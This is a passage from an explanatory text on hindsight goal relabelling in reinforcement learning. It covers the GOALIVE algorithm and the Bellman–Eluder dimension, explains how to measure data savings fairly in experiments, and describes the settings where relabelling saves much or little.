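Zheng and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, GOALIVE. It starts with a set of candidate Q-functions and repeats these steps:

1. Pick the candidate that promises the highest return for the real goal, and run its policy.
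2. If its predictions for the real goal fit the results, stop and return this policy.
3. Otherwise, collect more runs with the same policy and compute each candidate's average *Bellman error* for every goal. This is the gap between the value it gives an action and the reward plus the value it gives the best next action.
4. Discard every candidate that has a large error for any goal.

The order of operations in step 3 matters if chance affects the outcome. The algorithm first averages the error for each goal and then picks the goal with the largest average. If it picked the worst goal separately for each run, even the correct Q-function would look wrong, because single outcomes differ from their average.

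The number of runs depends on the *Bellman–Eluder dimension*, a measure that *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) introduced for problems with too many states to list. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains it as the number of surprises the learner can meet before it must have found the right value function. For the lock with 20 dials, the dimension is at least 1,048,575 without relabelling, while Zheng and colleagues' version, which counts evidence from all goals, is 1. They prove that their version is never larger than the original, but the full bound also has terms that grow with the logarithms of the numbers of goals and candidates, so it doesn't guarantee that adding goals helps.

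The analysis makes strong assumptions. The learner must know the reward function for every goal, and its candidates must include the correct Q-function for all of them. In the lock example, each candidate's predictions for different goals are also related, because a single combination determines them for every pattern of lights. If a learner's estimates for different goals were unrelated, it could learn nothing about the other patterns from an error on one. A neural network's estimates are partly related because it uses the same parameters for every goal, but they aren't guaranteed to be related in the right way.

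GOALIVE is also impractical for large problems because it has to check every candidate against every goal. Zheng and colleagues describe ordinary relabelling with achieved goals as an approximation that needs less computation. They show that the achieved goal is the one with the largest error at the last step of a run in a deterministic world like the lock, so HER's simplest rule is optimal for that step.

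The lock experiment is a best case for relabelling, and it compares only learners that judge states by their estimated value. A learner that modelled the world could work out the combination from the lights without relabelling. Zheng and colleagues accept that model-based methods can need less data, but argue that errors in a learned model can accumulate during planning.

### Measuring the saving in an experiment

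Theory gives only the worst and best cases, so measuring the saving in a real system requires an experiment. The natural measure is the number of environment steps each method needs to reach a chosen success rate. Comparing success rates after the same number of steps can be very misleading. Suppose one method reaches 60% success after 40,000 steps and another after 60,000. If the slower method is still at 10% after 40,000 steps, the faster one looks six times as good at that point, although it needs only a third less data to reach 60%.

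The data total should include every step from demonstrations, runs for training a world model and any runs used to choose the best checkpoint. Relabelled copies don't count as new data. Scoring 530 runs for 1,000 goals produces 530,000 scores, but there are still only 530 independent runs. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) points out that labelling runs with random goals from the whole dataset makes the dataset much larger but fills it with failures.

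When HER is compared with a baseline that doesn't relabel goals, both should train on the same number of batches of the same size. With four extra goals per transition, HER stores each transition five times. If both programs train once on everything they have stored, HER makes five times as many gradient updates, and the baseline may do worse simply because it trained less.

The baseline should also be tuned as much as the new method. In a simulated maze, *C-Learning* (2020) found that choosing the right mixture of relabelled goals could halve an older method's final distance from the goal, so a new method can easily beat a baseline whose mixture nobody tuned.

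Computation should be reported separately from steps, because whether a saving in steps is worthwhile depends on how long each step takes. Suppose method A needs 100,000 steps and ten hours of computation, and method B needs a million steps and one hour. On a robot that takes ten steps per second, A finishes after about 13 hours and B after about 29. In a simulator that runs a million steps per minute, A still takes about ten hours, while B takes about one. A single figure that combined steps and computation would hide this difference.

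**Test goals should be absent from training.** New goals within the training range are easier than goals outside it, so the two kinds need separate scores. *What Is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (2023) reports them separately, with 9 tasks of the first kind and 17 of the second. Relabelling can easily add test goals to the training data by accident. If the agent wanders into the north room without ever being commanded to go there, hindsight relabelling will make the north room a training goal. The experimenter must either remove such goals from the relabelled data too or state that "new" only means the goals were never commanded during training.

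A test of how much reuse saves should remove the reuse and change nothing else. The simplest way is to replace the relabelled copies with more copies that carry the commanded goal, keeping the network, the exploration and the number of updates the same. For an archive, the agent can search only the runs it made for the same kind of goal.

Even this comparison mixes two effects, because relabelling helps an arm learn more from the same data and also improves the data it collects later. Once the arm has learned to push a box, it starts to collect useful pushes, while the baseline goes on collecting misses. Someone who just wants a working robot can count both effects as savings. To measure the first effect alone, the experimenter has to train both learners on one fixed set of runs.

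Hoeffding's formula also applies to test runs. Ten runs determine a success rate only to within 43 percentage points, at 95% confidence. A more exact calculation for yes-or-no results gives a slightly narrower range. If a robot succeeds four times out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 12% to 74%. Many physical robot tests are about this small. Extra test runs of one trained policy measure only that policy, so a claim about a method requires several training runs.

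### Where the savings are large

The cannon experiments come closest to meeting these standards. Rescoring old shots cut the number of shots needed to less than a third and also helped with targets in unfamiliar areas. However, the policy had only three settings, and the cannon was simulated.

The largest gains occur when rewards are rare. On the robot-arm tasks of 2017, adding relabelling took the same learning algorithm from solving nothing to solving almost everything. The saving in data can't be expressed as a ratio, because the algorithm never reached that level of performance without relabelling.

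*Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) tested a harder version of the problem, in which the agent isn't told the goal and must infer it from a batch of its own attempts. Ordinary HER doesn't fit this setting, because the agent can't infer its task from a batch in which every transition has a different relabelled goal. The paper's method gives the whole batch the same new task.

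In tests on new tasks for a simulated point, a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, relabelling with a reward only for success did about as well as training with a reward that someone had designed to guide the agent. In these tests, relabelling therefore saved the work of designing that reward.

Having many goals also helps. LEO's large gain on 512 Craftax goals is fairly strong evidence, because Matthews and colleagues tuned all methods with equal budgets, repeated the training five times and measured speed separately. They also let each method practise only goals that had already occurred during its training. This rule helped the baselines, and LEO's lead was even larger without it. But LEO also changes the shape of the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data reuse. Reuse is still the likely cause, since the network change seems to hurt on easy goals.

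### Where they are small or absent

When the reward reflects gradual progress, the agent learns something about its commanded goal from every run, so relabelling adds less. This fits the 2018 robot benchmark, where the learner without HER usually performed better with dense rewards than with binary ones.

Data reuse also has little room to help when the goals are few and easy. On the simpler version of Craftax, with 136 goals, PPO did well while learning only from the goals it was commanded to pursue. The gain can also be small when the hard part is the same for every goal. Adding Dual LEO's second network made no noticeable difference to a four-legged robot in mazes. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the robot's main problem there is learning to walk, which every goal requires.

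More relabelling can slow learning. *Efficient Learning of High Level Plans from Play* (2023) tried several proportions of relabelled data, with ten training runs each, and found that higher proportions made the agent slower to reach the best policy. The paper's explanation is that the world in its tasks doesn't change smoothly, so what the agent learned about nearby goals didn't carry over to distant ones.

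Reuse saves least when the data never come near the new goal, as with the box that stayed 30 cm from its targets and the household agent that rarely used the lamp. If none of 530 runs of a policy reached a goal, the owner can be 95% confident that this policy reaches it less than 0.6% of the time, but the runs give no example of how to get there. Before relying on stored data for a new goal, it is worth scoring all the runs for that goal and looking at the best few. If even those are far from the goal, the robot will have to collect more data.
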